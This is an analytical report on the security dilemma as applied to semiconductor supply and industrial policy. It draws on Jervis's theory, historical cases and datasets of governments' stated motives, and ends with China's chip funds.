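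Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade once it depended on imports in war as well as peace. Such a navy could also cut off any other country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks they were partly right, because the fleet was aimed at Britain, but they overlooked what the Germans knew well, that Britain could seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel.

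Governments make the security dilemma worse when they don't notice it. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation feeling threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". If a state is sure that everyone knows its intentions are peaceful, it will take a rival's alarm as proof of guilt.

### Whether defence is easier, and whether it looks different

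Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is the **offence–defence balance**, or whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, states can answer each other's purchases with smaller ones, and an arms race dies down. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a state that wants peace may attack in a crisis. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the facts. In 1914 governments expected attackers to win quickly, and they learned only after the war had begun that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

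The other variable is **offence–defence differentiation**, or whether the means of defence look different from the means of attack. Forts can't be used to invade, while heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that plans to break through forts. Where such differences exist, a peaceful state can arm itself in a way that an aggressor would not, and others can see this. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, because the same weapon looks defensive to the state holding it and offensive to the state it is aimed at. Jervis replies that many cases are clear enough, even if the distinction is not always sharp.

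| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive means look alike** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states with moderate demands can all be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a build-up of attacking forces gives warning | Safest |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right-hand box. Later writers have questioned parts of the scheme. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes it harder for a peaceful state to prove itself, because every kind of state then buys defences and only a large concession sets a peaceful one apart. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm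 and whether to attack. They agree that a strong defensive advantage is best, but find that welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier.

Chips fit this scheme awkwardly. In trade, the closest equivalent to a defensive advantage is a supply that is easier to protect than to disrupt. Some mature chips may come close, since buyers can store them and more plants can make them. Advanced chips seem harder to protect. A leading-edge fab takes years to build, while a state that controls a chokepoint can order sales to stop, though it loses business by doing so. A state that expects such an order will hurry to stockpile chips, which gives its rival a reason to act before the stockpile is complete. That resembles the top left-hand box, although a country that loses its chip supply still keeps its territory.

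### The spiral model and the deterrence model

A government worried by a rival's behaviour can threaten or conciliate, and two models explain how either choice can lead to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them, drawing on a 1976 book by Jervis.

In the **spiral model**, a state punishes its rival and expects better behaviour, but the rival is frightened or angry and becomes more aggressive. The state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation, so conciliation would have been safer. In the **deterrence model**, a state makes concessions and expects better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and makes more of them. When the state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, so the state would have been safer standing firm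 from the beginning.

Each remedy is dangerous if the other model is true. In the 1930s, the British government, with the origins of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis writes that this policy was well designed for a Germany content with the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

The models alone don't show which one applies. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, observed that the two camps in the Cold War debate disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted rather than about how international politics works. According to the MIT handout, firmness is safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, and concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, its demands are illegitimate, or its gains help it to take more. Most governments would accept a country's wish for a secure chip supply as legitimate, which favours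 conciliation. But advanced chips also help their owner to develop better weapons and technology, which favours firmness.

States can also race without misreading each other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat the "tragic" spirals of ordinary security competition separately. Two governments might read each other correctly today and still compete, because neither can be sure who will govern the other country in ten years.

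### The economic security dilemma

In *The Economic Security Dilemma*, Edward Hunter Christie, a former NATO official, and Mikael Wigell of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs apply these ideas to trade. They argue that a spiral occurs only if states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, or pretend they cannot. They also think size matters. A state preparing for aggression from a low base has to make large changes, and foreign intelligence services can see that these go beyond modest precautions. Below some threshold, a rival's spending on economic security should therefore cause little worry. They do not say where the threshold lies, so their argument is of little help to a government judging a rival's very large chip fund.

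Christie and Wigell distinguish two kinds of economic security dilemma. The first concerns essential resources such as food and energy. An established power fears a rising one and threatens its access to these resources. The rising power looks for home production or other suppliers, and if it finds neither, it may go to war for what it needs. The second concerns high technology. The leading state tries to slow its rival's progress because it fears a future military disadvantage. The rival again looks for substitutes, but it can survive without the technology. Christie and Wigell therefore think it would be extraordinary for a state to start a war over it.

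A state whose rival withholds technology may expect harsher treatment to follow. Christie and Wigell therefore see value in American assurances to China that export controls would not grow into a campaign against its whole economy. Chips make such assurances harder to believe. Although they are high technology, a country that loses them also loses production of cars, phones and much else, so a broad enough chip embargo would start to resemble cutting off an essential resource.

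Economic spirals also differ from arms races in how states respond. A state that fears a rival's new aircraft builds its own, but a state that loses access to a rival's goods usually retaliates in a different area, where the rival depends on it. This makes it hard for either side to judge whether a response is proportionate. Precautions such as stockpiling can also cause alarm. Christie and Wigell illustrate their argument with a handful of cases but do not test it systematically, and they leave open whether economic spirals usually keep escalating or settle at a moderate level.

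### Dual-use distinguishability

Jervis's second variable needs some reworking for AI and chips, because states are less unsure whether a technology is for attack or defence than whether it is for military or civilian use. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), uses the term **dual-use distinguishability** for how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, an aggressor can hide military work behind civilian firms, and a peaceful state can't prove that it isn't doing so.

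Earlier writers attributed these misreadings to the technology, since a general-purpose AI model is harder to classify than a system for reading medical scans. Kot argues that the firm and the country also matter, because the United States worries much less about Taiwan's advanced chips than about China's. A foreign observer asks whether a firm sells to the armed forces and whether the state can give it orders. If the answer seems to be yes for many firms, the observer stops judging them one by one and distrusts the country's whole industry. Kot proposes measuring how closely a country's civilian and military industries are integrated and how far its private business is subordinate to the state.

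Kot's evidence is a single case, American export policy towards China since the 1990s. Washington used to approve sales to civilian users and refuse those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. Kot argues that as Chinese policy drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials found this distinction harder to maintain and moved to restrictions on the entire country. The sequence fits the theory, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as China's growing strength or the growing influence of hawks in Washington. Kot measures American fear largely by the strictness of the controls, so there is little separate evidence that fear connects Chinese policy to American restrictions. Kot also relies mainly on English-language sources, which suit a study of how Americans see China but reveal less about China itself.

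The United States does not score well on these measures either. Kot cites research finding that it mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation even more deeply than China does. By the same logic, Chinese officials should find it hard to believe that an American fab is purely civilian.

Governments can also stop observing such distinctions when relations break down. In 1909 the Declaration of London divided wartime trade into goods used only for war, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and goods unlikely to serve any military purpose. Governments abandoned these categories once the world wars began, because in a total war any imported good frees resources for the army.

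### A worked example of inference

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one assumption. A hypothetical observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival seeks primacy and a 70% chance that it is hedging. The rival then announces a large chip fund. The observer believes that 90% of primacy seekers and 80% of hedgers would set up such a fund.

Out of 100 such rivals, 30 seek primacy and 27 of them set up a fund. The other 70 are hedgers, and 56 of them set up a fund. So 27 of the 83 states with funds seek primacy, and the announcement of a fund raises the observer's estimate only slightly, from 30% to about 33%.

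Suppose a second observer wrongly thinks only 20% of hedgers would set up a fund. By that estimate, 14 of the 70 hedgers do so, and primacy seekers account for 27 out of 41 funds, or about 66%. Both observers saw the same fund and began with the same suspicion, so their conclusions differ only because they disagree about how likely a frightened but peaceful state is to set up a fund.

A government can easily mistake a rival's security hedge for a sign of hostile intent. If it considers itself harmless, it sees no reason for anyone to hedge against it. Acheson, for example, saw none. Jervis notes that states take alarm when a rival builds a railway or port with no commercial value, because it seems to have only a military use. Judging chip investments this way would lead to serious errors, because a security hedge is unprofitable by definition.

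Beliefs about the rival also persist. Someone who starts at 60% instead of 30%, and makes no mistake about hedgers, ends at about 63%. Jervis argued in a 1968 article that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and that this is often reasonable because nobody could think if every odd fact overturned a theory. As a result, a chip fund will seldom bring the views of hawks and doves closer together.

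### From inference to action

What the observers would do depends on what they stand to gain. Jervis illustrates this with the **stag hunt**, a game he takes from Rousseau. Hunters catch a stag if they all work together. If one chases a rabbit instead, that hunter gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will wait for it only if they trust the others to wait too.

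Give each state 4 points if both show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, then

value of restraint = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. Assume that hedgers restrain themselves and primacy seekers race.

| | Observer who expects 80% of hedgers to set up a fund | Observer who expects 20% |
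|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival seeks primacy | 32.5% | 65.9% |
| Chance that the rival restrains itself | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Value of restraint | 2.70 | 1.37 |
| Value of racing | 2.67 | 2.34 |
| Choice | Restraint, by a hair | Race |

The second observer's decision to race may then provoke the behavior it suspected. A rival that was only hedging sees a competitor racing and has good reason to race too, which makes the suspicion look correct. Each ends up with 2 points instead of the 4 it could have had.

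The opposite error, wrongly trusting a rival, loses more points in a single round than wrongly racing, which loses only a few hundredths of a point here. Suppose only 20% of hedgers would set up such a fund, but an observer assumes 80%. The observer shows restraint, although the rival probably seeks primacy, and can expect 1.37 points instead of the 2.34 that racing would have brought. The comparison between the two errors changes once the rival can respond. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would lead the first observer to race as well.

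The payoffs can change, however. Jervis stresses that states can wait and see if being cheated would not ruin them. If restraint against a racing rival brought 1 point instead of 0, a state would need only a 50% chance of the rival's restraint to justify its own, and the first observer could relax. A stock of chips or a second supplier might have this effect. Supply resilience can therefore make a state less likely to race, unless it makes the state so secure that it feels free to exploit others.

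Officials can also bias their analysis by leaving out a possible outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

### The missile gap

The best-known American overestimate of a rival's build-up is the missile gap of 1958–61. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, US intelligence had used photographs from the first spy satellites to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which put the Soviet Union behind the United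 States.

The analysts calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and gave too much weight to the possibility that they would make that many. They overestimated the number because of what they believed about Soviet motives. An observer reasons the same way when they see a large chip fund and assume that the state will build every plant it can afford.

Even so, this is an imperfect example of a spiral. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about missile production, so the Americans were partly the victims of a bluff. Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Domestic politics and the wish for a reliable deterrent would have produced some of those missiles without any misreading.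 Satellites could at least count launchers, whereas a photograph of a chip fab cannot show whether its owner wants insurance or dominance.

### Self-sufficiency before the Second World War

Germany and Japan are the strongest cases on the other side, because both tried to do without foreign supplies in the 1930s and then went to war. Under its Four Year Plan of 1936, Germany paid for synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber and low-grade iron ore, often at far more than the world price. In a secret memorandum on the plan, Hitler demanded that the armed forces and the economy be ready for war within four years, and wrote that the lasting solution lay in more territory. A foreign observer could still have seen the plan as a hedge, because the Allied blockade of the First World War had left Germans hungry, and a government that merely feared another blockade would have wanted the same factories.

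Observers who lacked the memorandum could still compare German arms with German needs. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully, and asked what the further armaments were for. Jervis warns that this comparison can mislead, because states underestimate how threatening they look and so underestimate what a rival could reasonably need for defence.

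Japanese officers concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country without its own raw materials would lose a long war. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, began a full-scale war in China in 1937, and planned a synthetic fuel industry that never came near its targets. It still bought most of its oil from the United States, and lost that supply when Washington froze Japanese assets in July 1941. Japan attacked in December. Jervis attributes part of the earlier expansion to fear for wartime supplies, and thinks a guarantee of access would have removed that motive. Japan also had other motives, which a guarantee would not have removed. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, writes that Japan's leaders would have had to give up their domination of China to avoid war, and regarded this as "tantamount to sacrificing their national survival".

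To judge whether seeking self-sufficiency predicts aggression, an observer needs to know how often peaceful states seek it too, and the second observer in the example got that frequency wrong. Two aggressors that sought it are not enough evidence. Ireland also pursued self-sufficiency in the 1930s, behind high tariffs, and stayed neutral in the war. Famous failures are also hard to learn from. Jervis notes that the people who were right about Hitler did not always reason better than those who were wrong, and that a state's intentions may remain uncertain even when historians have all the records.

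### Trade expectations

Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, offers a way to separate fear from ambition. Christie and Wigell consider his **trade-expectations theory** the best account of how the struggle for essential resources leads to war. In this theory, dependence on foreign goods can make a state more peaceful or more warlike. Leaders who expect trade to continue have much to lose from a war, but those who expect a cut-off and can find no substitute may fight while they still can. Copeland argues that German leaders before 1914 saw the other great powers moving towards economic containment, and that Japanese leaders had worried about access to resources and markets since 1880.

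What came before a state's drive for self-sufficiency can help explain it. A state that starts a programme after embargoes or threats, and slows it when suppliers offer believable guarantees, seems to be acting out of fear, but speeding up while suppliers are eager to sell suggests another aim. Suppliers can test the motive by offering guaranteed supply, as they have done with nuclear fuel for states that forgo their own enrichment plants.

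Fear is not always reassuring, since in Copeland's theory frightened states are the ones that attack. A state that plans a war will also expect its supplies to be cut off because of those plans. Germany and Japan both had real grounds to fear for their supplies, but much of the danger came from what they were doing or meant to do. It is more useful to ask whether a state would expect to lose its supplies even if it kept the peace. American chip controls give China a reason to expect this, whatever else it may want.

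Russia before 2022 shows how hard a state's motives can be to read. Christie and Wigell describe how its government built up its finances and replaced some imports with domestic production. Western sanctions after the seizure of Crimea in 2014 gave it a motive to do so even if it planned no further aggression. They argue that these steps should have looked ominous alongside rearmament, large exercises and the use of force in Ukraine and Syria. Germany instead deepened its dependence on Russian gas with the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. Between September 2021 and January 2023, EU governments set aside €540 billion to protect households and firms from the energy crisis. Russia's preparations still had major gaps when it invaded, so anyone waiting for it to become fully self-sufficient would have taken alarm too late. Its central bank had cut its exposure to the United States but increased its exposure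 to Germany, and the freezing of its reserves caught it unprepared.

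## What governments say: datasets of stated motives

Governments usually give reasons for their industrial policies, and those reasons are another kind of evidence about motive. Officials may not be candid in any single case, but researchers who collect stated reasons in the same way across many countries and years can find changes they couldn't see in one speech.

### How the observatory works

The main international dataset is the New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO). Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) run it with Global Trade Alert, a group that has tracked government measures affecting trade and investment since November 2008. NIPO's data start in January 2023, and *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) extends them back to 2009.

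The group includes a measure in its database only if a government, acting on its own, has taken it or set a date for it, and the measure is likely to change international commerce by treating domestic firms differently from foreign ones. A grant to a domestic chipmaker counts because its foreign competitors get nothing, but a minister's speech does not count. The group leaves out technical and health standards, which would otherwise overwhelm the database.

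Evenett and colleagues took from this database the measures of 75 jurisdictions, which together produce 94% of world output. They kept a measure if it had at least one of four stated motives or affected goods or services on their lists of strategic products, such as critical minerals, advanced technology, and goods with both civilian and military uses. A chip subsidy can therefore be in the data with several of these motives or none.

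| Motive | What the government's explanation refers to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic competitiveness | Home competitiveness or innovation in a strategic product or sector | 80% | 83% |
| Supply-chain resilience | More stable or secure local supplies, except food | 83% | 75% |
| National security or geopolitical concern | Military security, "national security" by name, or the risk from a country or class of countries | 90% | 93% |
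| Climate | Lower emissions and other environmental aims | 84% | 87% |

The competitiveness category is close to the efficiency motive, and supply-chain resilience is close to a security hedge. The security category mixes hedging with the primacy motive. In March 2023 the United States cited national security when it favoured domestic circuit boards in government contracts. That preference could be purely a hedge, but an export ban meant to hold back a rival's army would get the same label, and so do sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine. No category covers jobs or regional interests, so domestic politics doesn't appear.

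### Labelling the earlier years

People labelled the 2023 measures by hand. For 2009–2022, Evenett and colleagues used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Meta that researchers often use to classify text. For each motive, they trained it on four-fifths of the 2023 descriptions and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times with different random splits, averaged the ten models' probabilities, and assigned the motive to a measure if the average exceeded 60%.

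The last two columns of the table give the model's test results for precision (the share of its labels that agree with the human ones) and recall (the share of the human labels that it finds). If people would label 100 measures as supply-chain resilience, the model finds 75 of them and wrongly adds about 15 others, for a total of about 90. For competitiveness, the total is about 104. Errors of this size are too small to create a large trend, but they make the label on any one chip plant unreliable.

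Those results all come from 2023 texts, however. Officials in 2010 may have described the same worries in other words, in which case the model would miss some early security measures and make the later rise look too steep. The early counts could also be too high, because false alarms make up a larger share of the labels when a motive is rare. Finding out which error is larger would require a hand-labelled sample from the early years.

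The model also works from Global Trade Alert's summary of a measure rather than the law itself. Summaries of import and export barriers are often short and factual, so they may omit a reason the government gave.

### The break around 2020

The extended dataset holds 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023. About 85% of them favour local firms over foreign ones, and China, the European Union and the United States account for 53% of the total. Evenett and colleagues tested every feasible month for a change in trend and found the strongest statistical evidence for November 2019, after which measures accumulated much faster. Separate tests by motive, policy instrument and income group also gave dates around 2020.

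The break comes slightly before the COVID-19 pandemic. Evenett and colleagues count the pandemic among the break's main triggers, along with worry about dependence on geopolitically distant suppliers. A statistical break gives only an approximate date, so the pandemic could still be a cause. It can't be the only cause, because governments kept adding measures at the higher rate as the emergency ended.

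Competitiveness and climate were the most common motives throughout. Security and supply-chain resilience were rare at first but grew quickly after 2020. In 2023, competitiveness was the motive for more than a third of measures, climate for 28%, security and geopolitics for about a fifth, and resilience for 15%, according to the Swiss business school IMD.

Governments use very different instruments depending on the motive they state. Domestic subsidies made up 10% of security measures in 2020–2023, compared with 75% of competitiveness measures, 76% of resilience measures and 92% of climate measures. Export barriers rose from 7% of security measures before 2020 to 22% afterwards. Unusual instruments, such as controls on commercial transactions, rose from 5% to 37%, which may partly reflect the sanctions on Russia.

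Multiplying these percentages by IMD's shares gives a rough picture of the reasons governments give for subsidies. Out of every 100 measures in 2023, about 26 were subsidies for competitiveness, 26 for climate, 11 for resilience and 2 for security. The rise in security language therefore comes mostly from trade barriers and sanctions. Governments that pay for factories seldom cite national security and more often cite secure supplies.

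### Which products governments support

Governments' choice of products is a check on what they say. Evenett and colleagues tested it with a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with others:

new measures(c, p, t) = α(c, t) + γ(p, t) + θ(c, p) + β × X(c, p, t − 1) + error

Here c is the country, p the product and t the year. α accounts for how active the country was that year, γ for how much support the product attracted worldwide, and θ for how the country usually treats that product. X is a set of product features from the previous year, and β shows whether those features are associated with more or fewer new measures.

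One feature is reliance on politically distant suppliers. The economists measure the political distance between two countries by how differently they vote in the UN General Assembly, and weight it by each supplier's share of imports. A country that buys 70% of a product from a supplier at distance 3 and 30% from one at distance 1 has an exposure of 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1). They measure comparative advantage as a country's share of world exports of the product divided by its share of all world exports.

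| Feature of the product in the previous year | Estimate, 2009–2015 | Estimate, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from geopolitically distant suppliers | −0.059 | 0.030 |
| Measures by other countries, weighted by their exports | −0.311 | 0.452 |
| The country's comparative advantage | 0.003 (not significant) | −0.009 |
| The country's own existing measures | −0.281 | 0.152 |

In the early years, governments tended not to target products that they bought from distant suppliers or products that other countries supported. In the later years they targeted both kinds, and also favoured products in which they were weak exporters. Evenett and colleagues take this as a sign of "derisking" (reducing dependence on rivals) and of tit-for-tat, in which one country's support provokes another's.

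The results are less clear for rich and poor countries separately. The paper attributes the change on distant suppliers to emerging and developing economies, which avoided such products before 2020 and showed no significant tendency either way afterwards. Advanced economies targeted these products in both periods, although they seldom cited security in the first. They may have been hedging without saying so, or protecting firms from Chinese competition and later citing security as a more respectable reason.

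The evidence for tit-for-tat also weakens, because the link with foreign support is never clearly positive in either group of countries. In both, it was negative before 2020 and close to zero afterwards. The paper's conclusion suggests that advanced economies drove the turn towards weaker export industries, but the separate estimates for the level of comparative advantage are statistically insignificant for both groups. Advanced economies do, however, account for the tendency to add new support where support already exists.

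Evenett and colleagues separate the measures by stated motive and find that, after 2020, those labelled as security or resilience disproportionately targeted products from distant suppliers, while competitiveness measures did not. This is what one would expect if the governments meant what they said. Climate measures followed the same pattern as the security ones, possibly because China makes so much of the world's clean-energy equipment.

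This test is poorly suited to chips because it checks for dependence on rivals, while the main worry about advanced chips is dependence on Taiwan, a friendly supplier that a rival threatens. Taiwan also has no vote in the General Assembly.

### China, the European Union and the United States

The IMF study mostly pools data across countries. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) extends the series to December 2024 and compares the three largest economies. Fernando Martín Espejo works at Global Trade Alert and co-wrote the IMF study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

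China cited competitiveness in about two-thirds of the measures for which it stated a motive in 2009–2016. Competitiveness remained its most common motive throughout, though security motives gained steadily after 2020. The United States also cited competitiveness most often at first, but by 2020–2022 it cited national security or geopolitics in more than a third of measures with a stated motive, and the share was higher still in 2023–2024. Security motives rose more sharply there than in China or the European Union. The European Union cited climate in nearly half of its measures in 2017–2019 and later shifted gradually towards secure supplies and geopolitical resilience.

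Because these figures are shares, the share for competitiveness can fall without any government caring less about it. If a country has 60 competitiveness measures and 20 security measures, competitiveness has a share of 75%. If it later has 60 of each, the share falls to 50%. Part of the latest change could also come from the labelling method, because people labelled the measures from 2023 onwards and a model labelled most of the earlier ones.

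Most of the Chinese subsidies in the database come from companies' own disclosures, and a company can report a grant without explaining why the state paid it. Before 2020, many of China's trade restrictions had no stated motive either. The finding that China prefers the language of competitiveness is therefore based only on the measures with stated motives, which may not be typical of its policy as a whole.

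The sectors that each economy supported give a different impression. Martín Espejo counts dual-use and advanced technology products as strategic. More than four-fifths of Chinese subsidy measures already went to such products in 2009–2016, and over 90% did from 2017. The American share rose from about a third to roughly three-quarters by 2020–2022. So the United States changed both its stated reasons and its targets, while China's targets changed little. A foreign official could read China's choices as evidence of a long-standing security motive or simply of a wish for profitable high-technology industries, because both motives favour many of the same products.

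### How quickly subsidies follow one another

Martín Espejo also measured how often one of the three economies subsidised a product within twelve months of a subsidy by another. In 2009–2016, one-third to two-thirds of subsidies followed another economy's within that time, depending on the pair. After 2020 the share often exceeded 60–80%, especially when China or the United States had subsidised first. The paper calls this pattern "sequential and escalatory".

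Some of the increase would have occurred even if the governments had ignored each other, because the yearly number of measures in the data rose from about 1,100 before 2020 to nearly 1,900, a factor of 1.7. Suppose one government subsidises a given product at random times, on average 0.7 times a year. The chance that at least one subsidy falls in any twelve-month period is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. If its subsidies rise by the same factor, to 1.2 a year, the chance becomes 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. A second government that ignores the first would then appear to "follow" it 70% of the time instead of 50%.

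Governments also react to the same events. A chip shortage could lead the US, the EU and China to subsidise the same product within a year without responding to one another. To show imitation, researchers would have to compare these rates with those that chance and common shocks would produce.

Import barriers are better evidence of a reaction, because a government that restricts imports from a subsidising country is more plausibly responding to the subsidy. By 2023–2024, more than half of the import barriers between several pairs of these economies came within a year of the targeted country subsidising the same product, though the same arithmetic inflates this figure.

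### Three million Chinese documents

Two other projects study a single country in much more depth. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) analyzed about three million documents that Chinese central, provincial and local governments issued from 2000 to 2022. They used Google's Gemini and other language models to identify the industrial policies and record each one's aims, target industries and tools. To limit invented answers, they had the models quote the passage supporting an answer and checked that the quotation was in the document.

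The models identified 768,387 documents as industrial policies. About 13% came from the central government, 45% from provinces and 38% from cities.

| Stated objective | All levels | Central | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social equity and welfare | 26% | 19% | 29% |
| Strategic industries | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| Innovation | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Employment | 13% | 10% | 15% |

Fang and colleagues call the promotion of strategic industries the most common objective, although welfare scores higher in their figures. Cities mention welfare and jobs more often than the central government does, which fits the domestic-politics explanation. Totals that come mostly from provinces and cities may therefore be a poor guide to what the central government intends. Fang and colleagues also find that control tightened from 2013, when cities began to follow higher levels of government more closely in choosing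 which industries to support.

The dataset's list of objectives has no category for security. It defines strategic industries as those critical to national or regional development, and puts work on "choke point" technologies under innovation, so a plan to replace an American chipmaking tool could count as innovation even if fear of an embargo inspired it. The dataset can't show how often Chinese officials cite security.

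Subsidies appear in only 41% of the industrial policies, and in 25% of those issued by the central government. The rest use other tools, such as market regulation, training and cheap land, so researchers who look only for subsidies miss more than half of the policies.

### Fifty years of American laws and orders

*The United States as an Active Industrial Policy Nation* (Ju, Li and Wei, 2026) covers all 12,167 acts of Congress and 6,030 presidential orders from 1973 to 2022. On average, 5.4 laws and 3.4 orders a year contained new industrial policies, regardless of which party held power. National security was as common a justification as economic competitiveness.

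The recent rise in American appeals to security may be a return to an earlier emphasis. Martín Espejo's series starts in 2009, just after the financial crisis, when a government would naturally talk about recovery and competitiveness. The fifty-year average doesn't rule out a real increase since 2017, but it counts against the idea that the US government only recently began to justify industrial policy on security grounds.

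Ju and colleagues also found about four times as many American policies for 2008–2022 as Global Trade Alert lists, using nearly the same definition. A count therefore depends heavily on which documents the researchers search. This makes comparisons between countries risky, since the search may be more thorough in one than in another.

### Counting measures and citing security

All these datasets count policies, so a small grant can weigh as much as the $72 billion South Korean programme that Goldberg and colleagues included. If a government announced ten small grants for competitiveness and one huge fund for secure supplies, the count would make competitiveness look ten times as important. The historical part of NIPO contains no subsidy values. One law can also produce several entries.

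Studying who receives subsidies avoids this problem. In *Geopoliticized Industrial Policy*, Lin and Zhu (2025) examine which American firms received federal subsidies between 2010 and 2021, rather than what officials said. They argue that the subsidies serve both to compete with other powers and to distribute benefits at home. No motive category in NIPO would capture the second aim.

Trade law also gives governments a reason to cite security, even when their main aim is to protect a domestic industry from imports. World Trade Organization rules restrict many subsidies and trade barriers but contain an exception for essential security interests. Martín Espejo notes that many recent measures rely on such exceptions, and that security justifications are harder to challenge and to reverse.

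This incentive helps explain why security labels cluster on trade barriers, where a legal defence is most useful. It explains the increase after 2020 less well, because the exception dates from the 1940s. Other rules encourage governments to state other motives. The European Union, for example, limits its members' subsidies but relaxed the limits during the pandemic and the energy crisis, so member states had reason to present their support as a response to those emergencies.

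Stated motives are more informative when governments have a reason not to state them. A government that says it is paying extra for secure supply admits that its plant is uneconomic, and one that says it wants to lead the world alarms its rivals. Citing "competitiveness" is less informative because it commits a government to very little and is compatible with almost any aim.

### Semiconductors alone

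Neither the IMF study nor Martín Espejo's reports the motives for semiconductor measures separately, so it is unclear whether chip policies follow the general pattern. Global Trade Alert tags semiconductors as a sector, so its data could be used to count these motives. Governments may cite security more often for chips than for other industries. The United States now cites national security for most of its export restrictions that have a stated motive, and Martín Espejo links this to the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

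Statements about chip subsidies are more mixed. Duchâtel and Sel write in *Semiconductor Nationalism in China and the United States, and Europe's Choices* that Washington and Beijing both treat control of the chip supply chain as a matter of national security and have partly comparable stated goals. If so, the contrast between a United States focused on security and a China focused on competitiveness may be weaker for chips than for industry as a whole. According to the OECD, the European Chips Act aims to increase production, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and double Europe's share of the world market to 20%. IMF economists who give each motive in a measure equal weight would split such a law between competitiveness and resilience, even if its drafters cared more about one than the other.

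For China, Fang and colleagues report the timing and tools of chip policies but not their objectives. Policy documents on chips became much more common from 2018, especially at the city level. Of these documents, 61% offer subsidies (compared with 41% for Chinese industrial policy in general), 57% support research or the adoption of technology (compared with 24%), and 20% use government investment funds (compared with 7%). The increase began in the year the United States cut off ZTE, which suggests that fear of losing foreign supply was a motive. But once Beijing had made chips a priority, cities had their own reasons to join in, including money and jobs.

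## China: chip self-reliance and AI

China's government was paying for a chip industry long before the United States cut off ZTE in 2018. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, traces the wish for an "independent and relatively complete industrial system" back to the First Five-Year Plan of 1953. Since then, Chinese leaders have become more anxious about foreign supply and have started paying for different parts of the supply chain, and these changes are better evidence of their motives than the original wish.

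### The 2014 plan and the Big Fund

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry. They called for annual sales above 350 billion yuan by 2015, then growth of more than 20% a year until 2020, and volume production of 16- and 14-nanometre chips by 2020. The main parts of the industry were to match the best in the world by 2030. A government that cared only about growth could have set all of these targets.

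The guidelines also set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, commonly called the "Big Fund". It buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, so the state can in principle sell them at a profit and invest again. Its backers include the finance ministry, state banks and the state tobacco monopoly, and it has raised money three times.

| Phase | Size | Main targets |
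|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Mostly fabs, with smaller sums for chip design and packaging |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Fabs again, with more for manufacturing tools and materials |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Tools, materials, and memory and processors for AI |

The growing interest in tools and materials looks like hedging. A Chinese fab that can buy Dutch or American machines has little commercial reason to want a Chinese copy, but a fab that expects to lose access to them does. However, ASML's profits show that toolmaking can also be a very good business, so this interest does not prove a security motive. The third phase is larger than the earlier ones, but the fund's registration runs until 2039, so the money may not be spent any faster.

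The Big Fund provides only part of the money. Provinces and cities run their own investment funds, which DiPippo and colleagues criticise for corruption, short time horizons and rules that tie investments to one place. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators also opened cases against several of the Big Fund's managers.

### Goals older than the American restrictions

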